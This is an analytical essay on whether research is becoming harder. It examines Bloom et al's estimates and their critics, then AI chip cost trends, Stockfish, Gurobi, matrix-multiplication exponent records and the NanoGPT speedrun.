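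The comparison with the whole economy depends partly on how progress is measured. Doubling total factor productivity (TFP) would double what the economy produces from the same labour and capital, a much bigger change than doubling the number of transistors on a chip. Even for chips, measuring progress by transistor width instead of the number of transistors that fit into a given area would double β to about 0.4 and halve r to about 2.6.

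The assumption about λ matters less. Bloom and colleagues repeat their calculation with λ set to 0.75, to allow for researchers duplicating one another's work, and find that research productivity in chips fell by 5.1% a year. That lowers β to 0.15, but r is still about 5, because on the steady path r equals the growth rate of density divided by the growth rate of effort.

### Crops, medicines and companies

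Bloom and colleagues applied the same method to several other fields:

| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yield (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn yield (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 |
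| Cotton yield (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% | none given |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | −7.2% | none given |
| Company sales | three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 3.4 |

The estimates for crops are much less certain than the one for chips. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, so the crop estimates rest on one doubling instead of more than twenty. Taken literally, a β of 7.2 would mean that the next doubling of corn yields takes nearly 150 times as much research as the last. The results also depend a good deal on what counts as crop research. When research on pesticides and herbicides is included, research productivity for cotton actually rises.

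For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure output in years of life saved, because life expectancy doesn't grow exponentially. In the United States it has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Among women, the highest life expectancy of any country has risen by 2.4 years per decade since 1840. They give no β for these series because its value would depend on the units.

The productivity of cancer research rose before it fell. From 1975 to the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial was associated with more and more years of life saved. The figure then dropped from more than eight years per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. So improvements in a field can become easier to find for a while, perhaps after a discovery creates new lines of research, and a β estimated over the whole period would not show this rise.

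The company data cover a wider range of industries but are weaker evidence about ideas. Bloom and colleagues followed 469 publicly traded firms over three decades and treated sales growth as the output of the firms' research. Sales can grow or shrink for many other reasons, and the main sample includes only decades in which a firm's sales grew. When they relaxed that rule, the sample grew to 986 firms and research productivity still fell by about 10% a year.

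### Which spending counts as chip research

Chip companies do a lot of research that has nothing to do with packing in more transistors. In 1970, three quarters of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. Bloom and colleagues therefore tried several ways of counting. The last column here divides each result by the 35% growth of density:

| R&D counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Fall in research productivity per year | Implied β |
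|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 |
| Each firm's R&D weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer specialised firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 |
| All R&D of chip firms, with those others at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 |

An earlier draft by Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort rose more than 75-fold. The 347-fold rise at Intel is the least informative estimate, because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and most of the rise reflects its growth from a start-up into a very large company. The other methods give a β between 0.14 and 0.22, a fairly narrow range given how much the counts differ.

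Intel's size was another reason for the recount on Nintil. Intel spent far more on research than any other chip company, so perhaps it was getting worse at finding ideas while its competitors were not. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's R&D spending grew 6.7-fold, while its rival AMD's grew 2.4-fold. From 2016 to 2020, AMD's processors became six times faster on a standard test, while Intel's became 50% faster. But AMD no longer makes its own chips, so a fair comparison must also include research by its manufacturer, TSMC, and by equipment suppliers.

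That accounts for the eightfold rise in effective researchers. Nintil's author concludes that the original result stands, since eightfold matches the lowest estimate Bloom and colleagues made for the industry. But his recount points to a steeper decline, because their eightfold rise took 43 years and his took only 20. His figures imply that effort grew by more than 10% a year and that β is about 0.3. They may exaggerate the rise for the same reason as the Intel figures, though, because TSMC was still a young company in 1995.

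A more hostile review came from Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They show how four assumptions could reverse the result:

1. Counting only semiconductor research reduces the 18-fold rise to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues had found themselves.
2. Semiconductors now have many other uses, such as solar cells and sensors. If this halves the share of the research that concerns transistor density, the rise is 4-fold.
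3. If the most talented people have moved to software, and the average chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas as before, effective effort has not risen at all.
4. If large, old companies make it twice as hard to get an idea into production, effective effort has halved.

Guzey and colleagues offer the exercise only to show how fragile the factor of 18 is, and they don't believe that effort stayed constant. The first two steps seem reasonable and together would lower β to about 0.09. The third is more doubtful, because dividing by wages already gives less weight to less able researchers, at least if pay reflects ability. The fourth changes the question, since a company that wastes its researchers' time does need more of them for each doubling. In a reply that Guzey and colleagues published with their essay, Bloom and his co-authors ask whether anyone really believes that the number of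 equally able researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 2005 as in 1975.

### Percentages or equal amounts

Guzey and colleagues also object to defining an idea as a constant percentage gain. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors to a chip, then from the same data, each researcher would have become about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014. A chip in 2014 gained over a million times as many transistors a year as one in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers.

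This is a fair objection to the title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", and Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit. The objection doesn't affect the value of β, because that calculation uses only the growth of density and effort, not a count of ideas.

The choice of unit matters more when comparing fields. Guzey and colleagues note that transistor counts are the only series in the study that clearly grows exponentially. Crop yields have risen in a straight line, as has US productivity since 1950, yet Bloom and colleagues measure both in percentages while measuring life expectancy in years. Bloom and colleagues answer that straight-line growth strengthens their case, because if adding the same amount each year takes exponentially more research, exponential growth must be harder still. That answer is convincing about exponential growth. But because the units differ, a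 10% annual fall in research productivity for corn and a 7% fall for heart disease don't measure the same thing.

The broadest evidence for straight-line growth comes from Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022), which preceded "Is Growth Additive?", a paper he co-wrote. Using British productivity data going back to 1600 and American data from 1890, he found that growth was best described by a series of straight lines that became steeper in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930. According to NYU Stern, where he teaches, the additive model outperformed the exponential one in every country with data. Jones and colleagues have since reported that professional forecasts of US productivity also fit the additive model better.

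Additive growth would explain the falling percentage rate but not the rise in research effort. Philippon writes in his conclusion that standard models predict that more researchers will speed up growth, whether it is linear or exponential, and that this hasn't happened.

Productivity statistics may also be a poor measure of what researchers achieve. Guzey and colleagues note that US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Recessions, management and the way labour and capital are divided among firms all affect TFP, which is a good reason to trust the β for chips more than the β for the whole economy.

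### More patents, less growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, place the slowdown elsewhere. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years, looking separately at the step from research to patents and the step from patents to growth. In the first step, they found that firms now get more patents for a given amount of R&D than they used to. In the second, firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this link stayed fairly steady. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that patents don't account for.

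An essay in Asterisk suggests that ideas have become harder to sell, not harder to find. If so, researchers are as inventive as ever, and the obstacle to growth comes after the invention. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* considers what this would mean for artificial intelligence. A large supply of AI researchers would solve the problem if it is only that each researcher achieves less, but would help much less if the obstacle comes later.

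The argument's weak point is that it treats patents as ideas. In the thin-tailed search models described earlier, each new record is a smaller improvement than the last, so patents can multiply while growth stays the same. The steady link between patenting and productivity doesn't rule this out, because it compares growth rates, and a firm that holds more patents than it used to needs more new ones for a 10% increase.

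Bloom and his co-authors had suggested that established firms might be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position, which would also produce patents without much growth. None of this changes the result for chips, because output there is measured by counting transistors and doesn't depend on patents or sales. In a review for the OECD, Clancy found considerable agreement about what the data show, despite intense debate.

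### AI chips since 2023

The chip data in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" stop in 2014, before companies began buying specialised AI chips in huge numbers. The most useful measures for these chips are computing per dollar and per watt. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. It measures performance as a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as an improvement.

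From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years, slightly faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives this rate.

Progress was uneven. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year, because most spending went to one generation of Nvidia chips whose price hardly fell. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled as buyers moved to the next generation, Blackwell. An analyst whose data ended in mid-2024 might have concluded that progress had almost stopped.

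A longer comparison shows no slowdown either. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times higher, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), an earlier Epoch AI estimate, gave a lower rate. The difference isn't good evidence of an acceleration, because the newer estimate weights each chip by its sales and covers only three years, with one big jump near the end.

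Performance per dollar also depends on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e offers more than twice the performance per dollar of the average chip sold in late 2025, partly because Google pays only what its manufacturing partners charge, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. If Nvidia cut its prices, performance per dollar would rise without any technical progress. Steady gains in performance per dollar also don't show that research productivity has stopped falling, since chip makers may be spending more and more on research to achieve them, as they did before 2014.

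Peak operations per second also does not always reflect improvements in memory and in the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for running AI agents. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Energy efficiency has improved more slowly than price. According to the electronics supplier ALLPCB, the performance per watt of graphics processors used in machine learning doubles every three years, or grows about 26% a year. The efficiency of the leading AI supercomputers grew somewhat faster in the years up to March 2025, at about 34% a year, almost entirely because their chips became more efficient. These figures show no sign of a slowdown, but they describe different machines, and the supercomputer data end before most of the Blackwell chips had been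 sold.

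## Chess engines, optimisation solvers and matrix multiplication

Faster chips speed up existing software, so the hardware has to be kept fixed to measure improvement in the software itself. In August 2026 METR collected seven records of this kind of improvement to find out whether AI had begun to speed up discovery. In one, the chess engine Stockfish gained strength at a steady pace. In another, the optimisation solver Gurobi was improving more slowly than before, and in a third, progress in the theory of matrix multiplication had almost stopped.

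### Fifty points a year

Stockfish is a free chess program, stronger than any human player. An independent tester has each development version play 20,000 games against Stockfish 15, on the same machine and with the same time limit. By this measure the engine gained about 675 Elo points from 2013 to 2026, or around 50 a year.

Elo ratings turn differences in strength into expected results, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. If player A's rating is D points above player B's, then A's expected share of the points is

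share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The odds are A's share of the points divided by B's, and they equal 10^(D/400), where D is A's rating lead. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 50 gives 1.33 to 1, or 57% of the points. An engine that gains 50 points a year therefore multiplies its odds against any fixed opponent by 1.33 each year. A version rated 675 points above the 2013 version has odds of 49 to 1 against it.

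On this scale Stockfish's progress is exponential. It is harder to say how much of the steadiness comes from the engine and how much from the scale, because strong engines draw so many of their games. In the chess forum thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, Jouni and Damas Clásicas (2025) discussed a match of 4,902 games between a new version and Stockfish 17. The new version won 1,605, lost 1,012 and drew 2,285. It scored 56% of the points, which gives odds of 1.28 and a lead of 42 Elo, but it won 1.59 games for each one it lost. Testers also count game pairs, in which the engines play the same opening twice with colours reversed, and the new version won 4.2 pairs for each one it lost.

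The release announcements from the Stockfish team give both Elo gains and game pairs:

| Release | Compared with | Elo gain | Game pairs won for each one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | version 15 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | version 16 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 18 | version 17 | up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | version 18 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

The Elo gains hardly change from one release to the next, while the ratio of game pairs falls by more than half and then continues to fall slowly. Someone who saw only the last column would probably conclude that progress was slowing. The words "up to" suggest that the team picked the most favourable of several tests, and the conditions may have differed between releases, so the figures should be read with some caution.

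Measured Elo gains also depend on the openings used in testing. If a new version wins three games for each loss but draws 98% of the time, it scores 50.5%, which is worth only 3.5 Elo points. Top engines now draw so often from balanced openings that in 2023 the Stockfish developers replaced those openings in their regular progress tests with positions that favour one side. With balanced openings, the same engine improvements would have produced smaller and smaller Elo gains.

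Progress can also be measured by speed. According to the Stockfish team, version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality. The versions came out a little over three years apart, so speed at equal quality rose by about 75% a year, against 33% a year for the odds. Speed grew roughly as the square of the odds, so a difficulty exponent calculated from speed would be half the one calculated from odds. Both measures grew exponentially over this period, which is some evidence that the steady growth isn't only a product of the Elo formula.

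The work behind those 50 points a year is mostly computer time. Volunteers lend their machines to test proposed changes, and the developers train the small neural network that evaluates positions. For version 19, the Stockfish team used hundreds of billions of training positions, all scored by a strong network from another project, Leela Chess Zero, so some of the effort behind Stockfish's gains took place outside Stockfish. The announcements give no total for testing or training, and without one a steady rise in Elo is weak evidence about research productivity. The returns parameter r would be 1 on the odds scale if effort also grew by a third a year, but if effort stayed level, improvements wouldn't have become harder to find.

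### The same test problems every year

Gurobi is a commercial program for planning problems, such as assigning crews to flights at the lowest cost. Many of the decisions must be whole numbers, such as the number of crews, and mathematicians call these problems mixed-integer programs. With each annual release, the company runs the old and new versions on the same machine and problems. The new version was faster than the old one by 13% in 2022, 8.6% in 2023, 13.1% in 2024 and 0.6% in 2025.

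Together these gains make the solver 1.4 times as fast over four years, an average of 8.7% a year. At that rate, speed doubles about every eight years. In her 2013 survey of algorithmic progress, Katja Grace reported that some algorithms for these problems had "roughly doubled in speed each year", which would make them 16 times as fast after four years.

Progress has almost certainly slowed, but the two figures exaggerate the slowdown, because tests on a fixed set of problems can understate a solver's most valuable gains. Suppose a set contains ten problems and the testers stop any run after 10,000 seconds. The old version solves nine in 100 seconds each but would need a million seconds for the tenth. The new version takes just as long on the nine and solves the tenth in 1,000 seconds. It is 1,000 times as fast on that problem, but the testers record only a factor of ten because they stopped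 the old version at 10,000 seconds. The recorded gain across all ten problems is 26% (using a geometric mean, as is usual for speed ratios), when it would have been 100% without the time limit.

Grace's yearly doublings, by contrast, probably overstate progress, because they came from running older algorithms on modern problems. People choose problems for a modern test set partly because current solvers can handle them, so an algorithm from ten years earlier may do very badly on them. Testing new solvers on a fixed set of problems has the opposite effect and makes new progress seem slow. One bias would inflate the recent figures, though, because developers who see the same problems every year can tune their solver to them.

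The 0.6% also comes from a single release. Gains in the three releases before it show no downward trend, and METR points out that with one release a year, the next could bring a large jump. But a company has little reason to understate its own gains, so the weak result for 2025 is probably real.

METR's collection includes a second record from the same field, from MIPLIB, a public library of mixed-integer programs. Its maintainers accept better solutions to problems that nobody has fully solved. Over 28 updates, contributors have sent in hundreds of improved solutions. The largest batches came in late 2019 and early 2020, and the rate has not risen since.

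### Forty years of one method

Multiplying two matrices, square grids of numbers with n rows and n columns, takes about n³ multiplications by the ordinary method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster method. When each matrix is cut into four blocks, the ordinary method multiplies eight pairs of blocks, while Strassen's multiplies seven. The same method works again inside each block, so doubling n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. The number of operations grows as n^2.8074, because 2^2.8074 is about 7.

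The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n, and the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power that any method can reach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries and, as Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains, writing them down takes about n² steps.

The exponent itself isn't a level that can rise or fall by a meaningful percentage. But it implies a proportional gain for matrices of any given size. The last column of this table gives the gain for matrices with a million rows, leaving out constant factors, which in practice are very large:

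| Date | Best proved exponent | Growth in work when n doubles | Fewer operations than the row above, by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 7.00 | – |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 5.19 | 390 |
| 2010 | 2.3737 | 5.18 | 1.025 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | 5.17 | 1.033 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 5.17 | 1.002 |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | 4.78 | 4.8 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 | 1.12 |

Between 1969 and 1990, mathematicians cut the operation count for matrix multiplication by an average of about a quarter each year. The six improvements after 2010 together lowered the exponent by 0.0024, which saves about 3% of operations.

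All records from the late 1980s until August 2026 came from the laser method, which combines many copies of a formula that computes several small products at once, then extracts one large matrix product from the result. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that the standard version could never reach an exponent below 2.3725, and that a broad class of variants could not get below about 2.3078. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described that year's record as the limit of what the method could achieve.

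Researchers did get a little further by finding waste in how the method combined its parts. Three days after METR published its survey, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) set another record in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They took the combining process one level deeper than before, which raised the number of adjustable quantities from about 25,000 to 7 million. Tuning these with ordinary machine-learning techniques gave 60% of the improvement. The rest came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the better versions. All this work lowered the exponent by 0.00016.

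The last three improvements had lowered the record by 0.00031, 0.00021 and 0.00016. If each later improvement had been three quarters the size of the one before, the record would have levelled off near 2.3707. That forecast would have fitted the recent data well but been badly wrong a month later.

### A new method and an exact answer

In September 2026 OpenAI's AI proved a bound of 2.258 on the matrix multiplication exponent, lowering the bound by 48 times as much as the six improvements after 2010 combined. In early October it reached 9/4, or 2.25. It had dropped the laser method and started from polynomial multiplication, which takes very little computation.

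OpenAI's proof showed that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, supplied explicit ones within weeks. Pass's version begins with a way to multiply one polynomial A by c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on, using only c multiplications:

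1. Form the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the variable.
2. Multiply each difference by A.
3. Shift the results by increasing powers of z and add them up. Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves AP₁ at the low end and AP₍c+1₎, with a minus sign, at the high end.
4. Read off AP₁ and use the differences to work out the other products one after another.

This alone saves nothing, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the polynomials it came from. But when c is large enough, the sum in step 3 has a gap between its two ends, and that gap has room for part of one more product. So c multiplications yield c + 2 results. Pass repeats the construction in many variables to compound the gain and then converts it into a rule for multiplying matrices. For a given c, the rule reaches any exponent above

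(3/2) · ln(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / ln(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.367, already lower than anything the laser method had achieved. It falls to 2.261 with c = 100 and 2.251 with c = 1,000, and approaches 9/4 as c grows.

In late October, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that no combination of the new method's ingredients could do better than 9/4. Like the 2015 limit on the laser method, this result left open whether another method could do better. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can. Zhou (2026) explains in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* that ω is exactly 9/4, whichever number system the entries come from.

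Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof works by contradiction. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to keep shrinking a certain kind of network that checks whether all the entries in a list are different. Such networks have a proven minimum size, so the algorithm cannot exist. The proof that ω equals 9/4 came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version from the source files and confirmed it with two separate checking programs.

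Few people expected this answer. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that he often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω was 2. He saw no strong argument for 2, but he also thought that proving any higher limit might be nearly as hard as resolving P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

By 1990, researchers had covered just over half of the distance from Strassen's exponent to 2, but 77% of the distance to the true floor. The laser method was closer to the end than almost anyone thought. Even so, a limit of the method stopped it in the 2010s, when the exponent could still fall by another 0.12. Nobody could tell from the sequence of records whether the limit lay in the method or in the problem itself.

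None of this speeds up real computers. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning that its constant factors are so large that it would be faster only for impossibly large matrices. Algorithms that people might actually run have improved only slightly since 1969. Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood (2026), in *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication*, reached an exponent of 2.8016 with a reasonable constant factor, compared with Strassen's 2.8074. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that difference in the exponent alone reduces the number of operations by about 5%.

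### Records and software bugs

In its survey, published in mid-August, METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven series. AI had set records in two of them, the NanoGPT speedrun and a similar contest to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, but the improvements were not unusually large. In the image contest, a system from the company Hiverge cut the best time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. Stockfish's developers had credited a language model with only one change, which made the engine 0.6% faster. The record for the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia text, had stood since October 2023. AI agents gathered and analysed all these data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

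The discovery of security flaws in software looked completely different:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, up to the date given |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

The more serious categories generally grew less, and the number of flaws that attackers were known to exploit grew much less.

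METR finds the contrast puzzling, because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. It suggests four possible reasons. People may be spending far more on searching for security flaws. Language models may be better at that work than at optimisation. Companies may be keeping their algorithmic improvements secret. Or the series that seem slow may have worse data.

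The matrix-multiplication result bears on the second of these reasons. METR had listed the exponent as a series in which every step was a human proof, and within two months an AI had lowered it more than people had since 1990. So a flat record in August was poor evidence that AI could not improve it. Secrecy remains plausible for algorithms that make money. OpenAI had little to lose by publishing a method too slow to use, but a company that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason to keep it secret.

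The way these series count discoveries could also explain much of the contrast. A new record has to beat every earlier attempt, while a bug only has to be one that nobody has reported. In the model of random draws, ten times as many attempts add only 2.3 new records on average. Ten times as much searching through code that still has plenty of undiscovered bugs should find nearly ten times as many bugs. The same increase in AI effort could therefore lead to many more reported bugs but few new records, even if the models were equally good at both tasks.

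## The NanoGPT speedrun: two years of recorded improvements to one training script

Records for chess engines and matrix multiplication show how much each improvement achieved, but rarely how much work it took. The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to showing both, because the code behind its records is public and METR has estimated how long contributors worked on them.

Keller Jordan started the contest in May 2024. Contestants train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text from the web. The clock stops when the model's loss on text it hasn't trained on reaches 3.28, meaning it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants all use the same kind of machine, with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and may change nearly everything else in the training script.

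Machines differ slightly in speed, so contributors time both the old and new scripts on their own machine, and the maintainer subtracts the difference from the official record. METR describes a case where the official record was 86.10 seconds. The contributor's machine took 86.74 seconds with the old script and 86.22 with the new one, so the record fell by 0.52 seconds.

Over 77 records, contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, making training 31 times as fast. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a time of 6.7 seconds on 28 October 2026, down from a previous record of 39.9 seconds.

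### The break after record 19

Brunborg lists every record since January 2025. Together with the starting time of 45 minutes, his list reveals a sharp change after record 19, which brought the time down to 188.5 seconds:

| Records | Time before | Time after | Average cut per record | Median cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–19 | 2,700 seconds | 188.5 | 13.7% | – |
| 20–43 | 188.5 | 137.0 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
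| 44–67 | 137.0 | 92.4 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 68–91 | 92.4 | 67.6 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 92 | 67.6 | 39.9 | 40.9% | – |
| 93 | 39.9 | 6.7 | 83.2% | – |

The averages are geometric, so if every record had cut the time by the average percentage, the total reduction would have been the same. They exclude changes to the timing method and software that added 4.8 seconds to the record in 2025.

After record 19, the average cut in training time per record fell to about a tenth of its earlier size, then hardly changed for 72 records. Few real series come closer to equal proportional gains. But the typical cut shrank over those records, and a few large ones kept the average up. Record 90 cut the time by 8.1%, and without it the last 24 of these records would average 1.0%.

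A power law describes the break but not the records after it. With training time and record number both on logarithmic scales, a line from the first record to record 19 has a slope of −0.90, and one from record 19 to record 77 has a slope of −0.56. A structural-break test that a reader posted on a forum gave similar slopes of −0.80 and −0.53. With a slope of −0.53, gains would shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the record number, from about 2.6% at record 20 to 0.6% at record 91. The three groups of records would then have averaged 1.8%, 1.0% and 0.7%. The actual averages did not decline this way, so a constant percentage gain per record fits this stretch better.

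Progress by date was less even. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from this period, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds. By its rough estimates, changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds, and faster code saved about 9. The earlier pause is weak evidence that improvements had become harder to find, because fewer people may have been working on the script.

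Most of the reduction in training time seems to come from doing less arithmetic. For *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, the AI tools Claude and Codex estimated how many operations the record-setting runs needed. The number fell roughly in proportion to training time, so faster execution of the same operations accounts for a fairly small part of the speedup.

### Borrowed ideas and invented ones

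In April 2026, METR classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from, with the help of Claude Code:

| Origin | Meaning | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | a technique taken directly from a paper or library | switching to Flash Attention 3, a software library | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted | existing work with significant changes | applying the skip connections of the U-net design | 3.0-fold |
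| Invented | an idea that originated in the contest | the Muon optimiser | 1.6-fold |

The three factors multiply to the total of 31, apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for a little over half of the progress, adapted ones for about a third and invented ones for about a seventh.

Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Early contributors were mostly catching up with published research. Record 12, for example, made training 30% faster, essentially by switching to FlexAttention, a new tool for the PyTorch software library. The break after record 19 therefore probably happened because contributors were running out of ready-made ideas to copy into the script.

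METR also graded each idea by how non-obvious it was: "shallow", "moderate", "deep" or "breakthrough". Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times as fast, and everything else added a factor of only 1.5. Unlike borrowed ideas, deep ones did not become rare as the contest went on. For example, record 58 introduced a new way of pairing up parts of the model's attention mechanism, and record 62 gave the model extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens.

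The best-known invention, Muon, came early, with record 3. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, many of which sit in large matrices. The proposed change to such a matrix is itself a matrix, and it usually acts strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest. Muon evens out these strengths. In one common version, it puts each strength x through this formula five times:

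x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A direction with strength 0.5 ends up at 0.77, and one with strength 0.1 ends up at 0.71, so the second has nearly as much influence on what the model learns despite starting five times weaker. The script doesn't need to calculate each strength separately, because a few matrix multiplications adjust them all at once, and graphics chips do those very fast. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted Muon.

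Muon remained useful after its own record. Several later records improved or retuned it, and contestants in the speedrun's separate optimiser-only track mostly start from it. In a list of percentage gains, only the time saved at record 3 is counted under Muon, and the rest is counted under its later versions.

### Sixteen hours for each 1%

In July 2026 METR published the effort estimates behind the figure of 16 hours per 1%. The two contributors it interviewed had set 25 of the 82 records up to that April, and they gave details of six:

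| Record | Main change | Cut in training time | Hours of work | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | passing information from each token to the next | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | a better approximation inside Muon | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | a different rule for shrinking parameters | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | changing the batch size during training | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | predicting several tokens at once | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
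| 58 | pairing attention heads | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| Total | | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

Most of these hours went into ideas that failed. Record 34 took about 20 hours of looking for an idea and a few hours of tuning. The contributor of record 58 tried about 30 ideas over about three days, and one worked. The hours per 1% improvement vary by a factor of 14, so luck evidently matters a lot, and six records are too few to show a trend.

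To cover the remaining records, METR had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code changes, discussions and logs and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed. Its estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1%. For the six records above, the contributors reported 1.58 times as many total hours as the model had estimated. METR multiplied all the estimates by that factor, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

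The 95% confidence interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, so a 1% gain could easily take anywhere from 11 to 26 hours. This uncertainty has less effect on the difficulty exponent β, which depends only on whether the hours needed for a 1% gain have changed. METR sees no increase in those hours as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Speed doubled only once over that period, so a stable number of hours implies a β near 0.

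One doubling is a short range for such an estimate. The effort needed for a 1% gain would have doubled over that range if β were 1, but would have risen by only 15% if β were 0.2, as for transistors, which is far too little to notice in these data. The estimates therefore count against a high β, but they don't show whether the speedrun differs from Moore's law.

They also depend heavily on a language model inferring months of human work from finished code. The contributor spent 40 hours on record 46, mostly on reading and experiments, but the model estimated about 7 because the final change was small. METR's instructions included examples of tasks that take half an hour, 4 hours, 10 hours and so on, which may have pulled the model's estimates towards the middle. But the instructions also said that later records involve more complicated code, which should have raised the later estimates, and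 they still showed no trend.

The totals omit a good deal of work. One contributor estimated that he spent around 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work reported in the interviews. The totals also leave out people who tried and never set a record, though ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the overall speed-up. Each gain therefore took more work than the totals show, but this would change β only if the missing share of all work had grown or shrunk over time.

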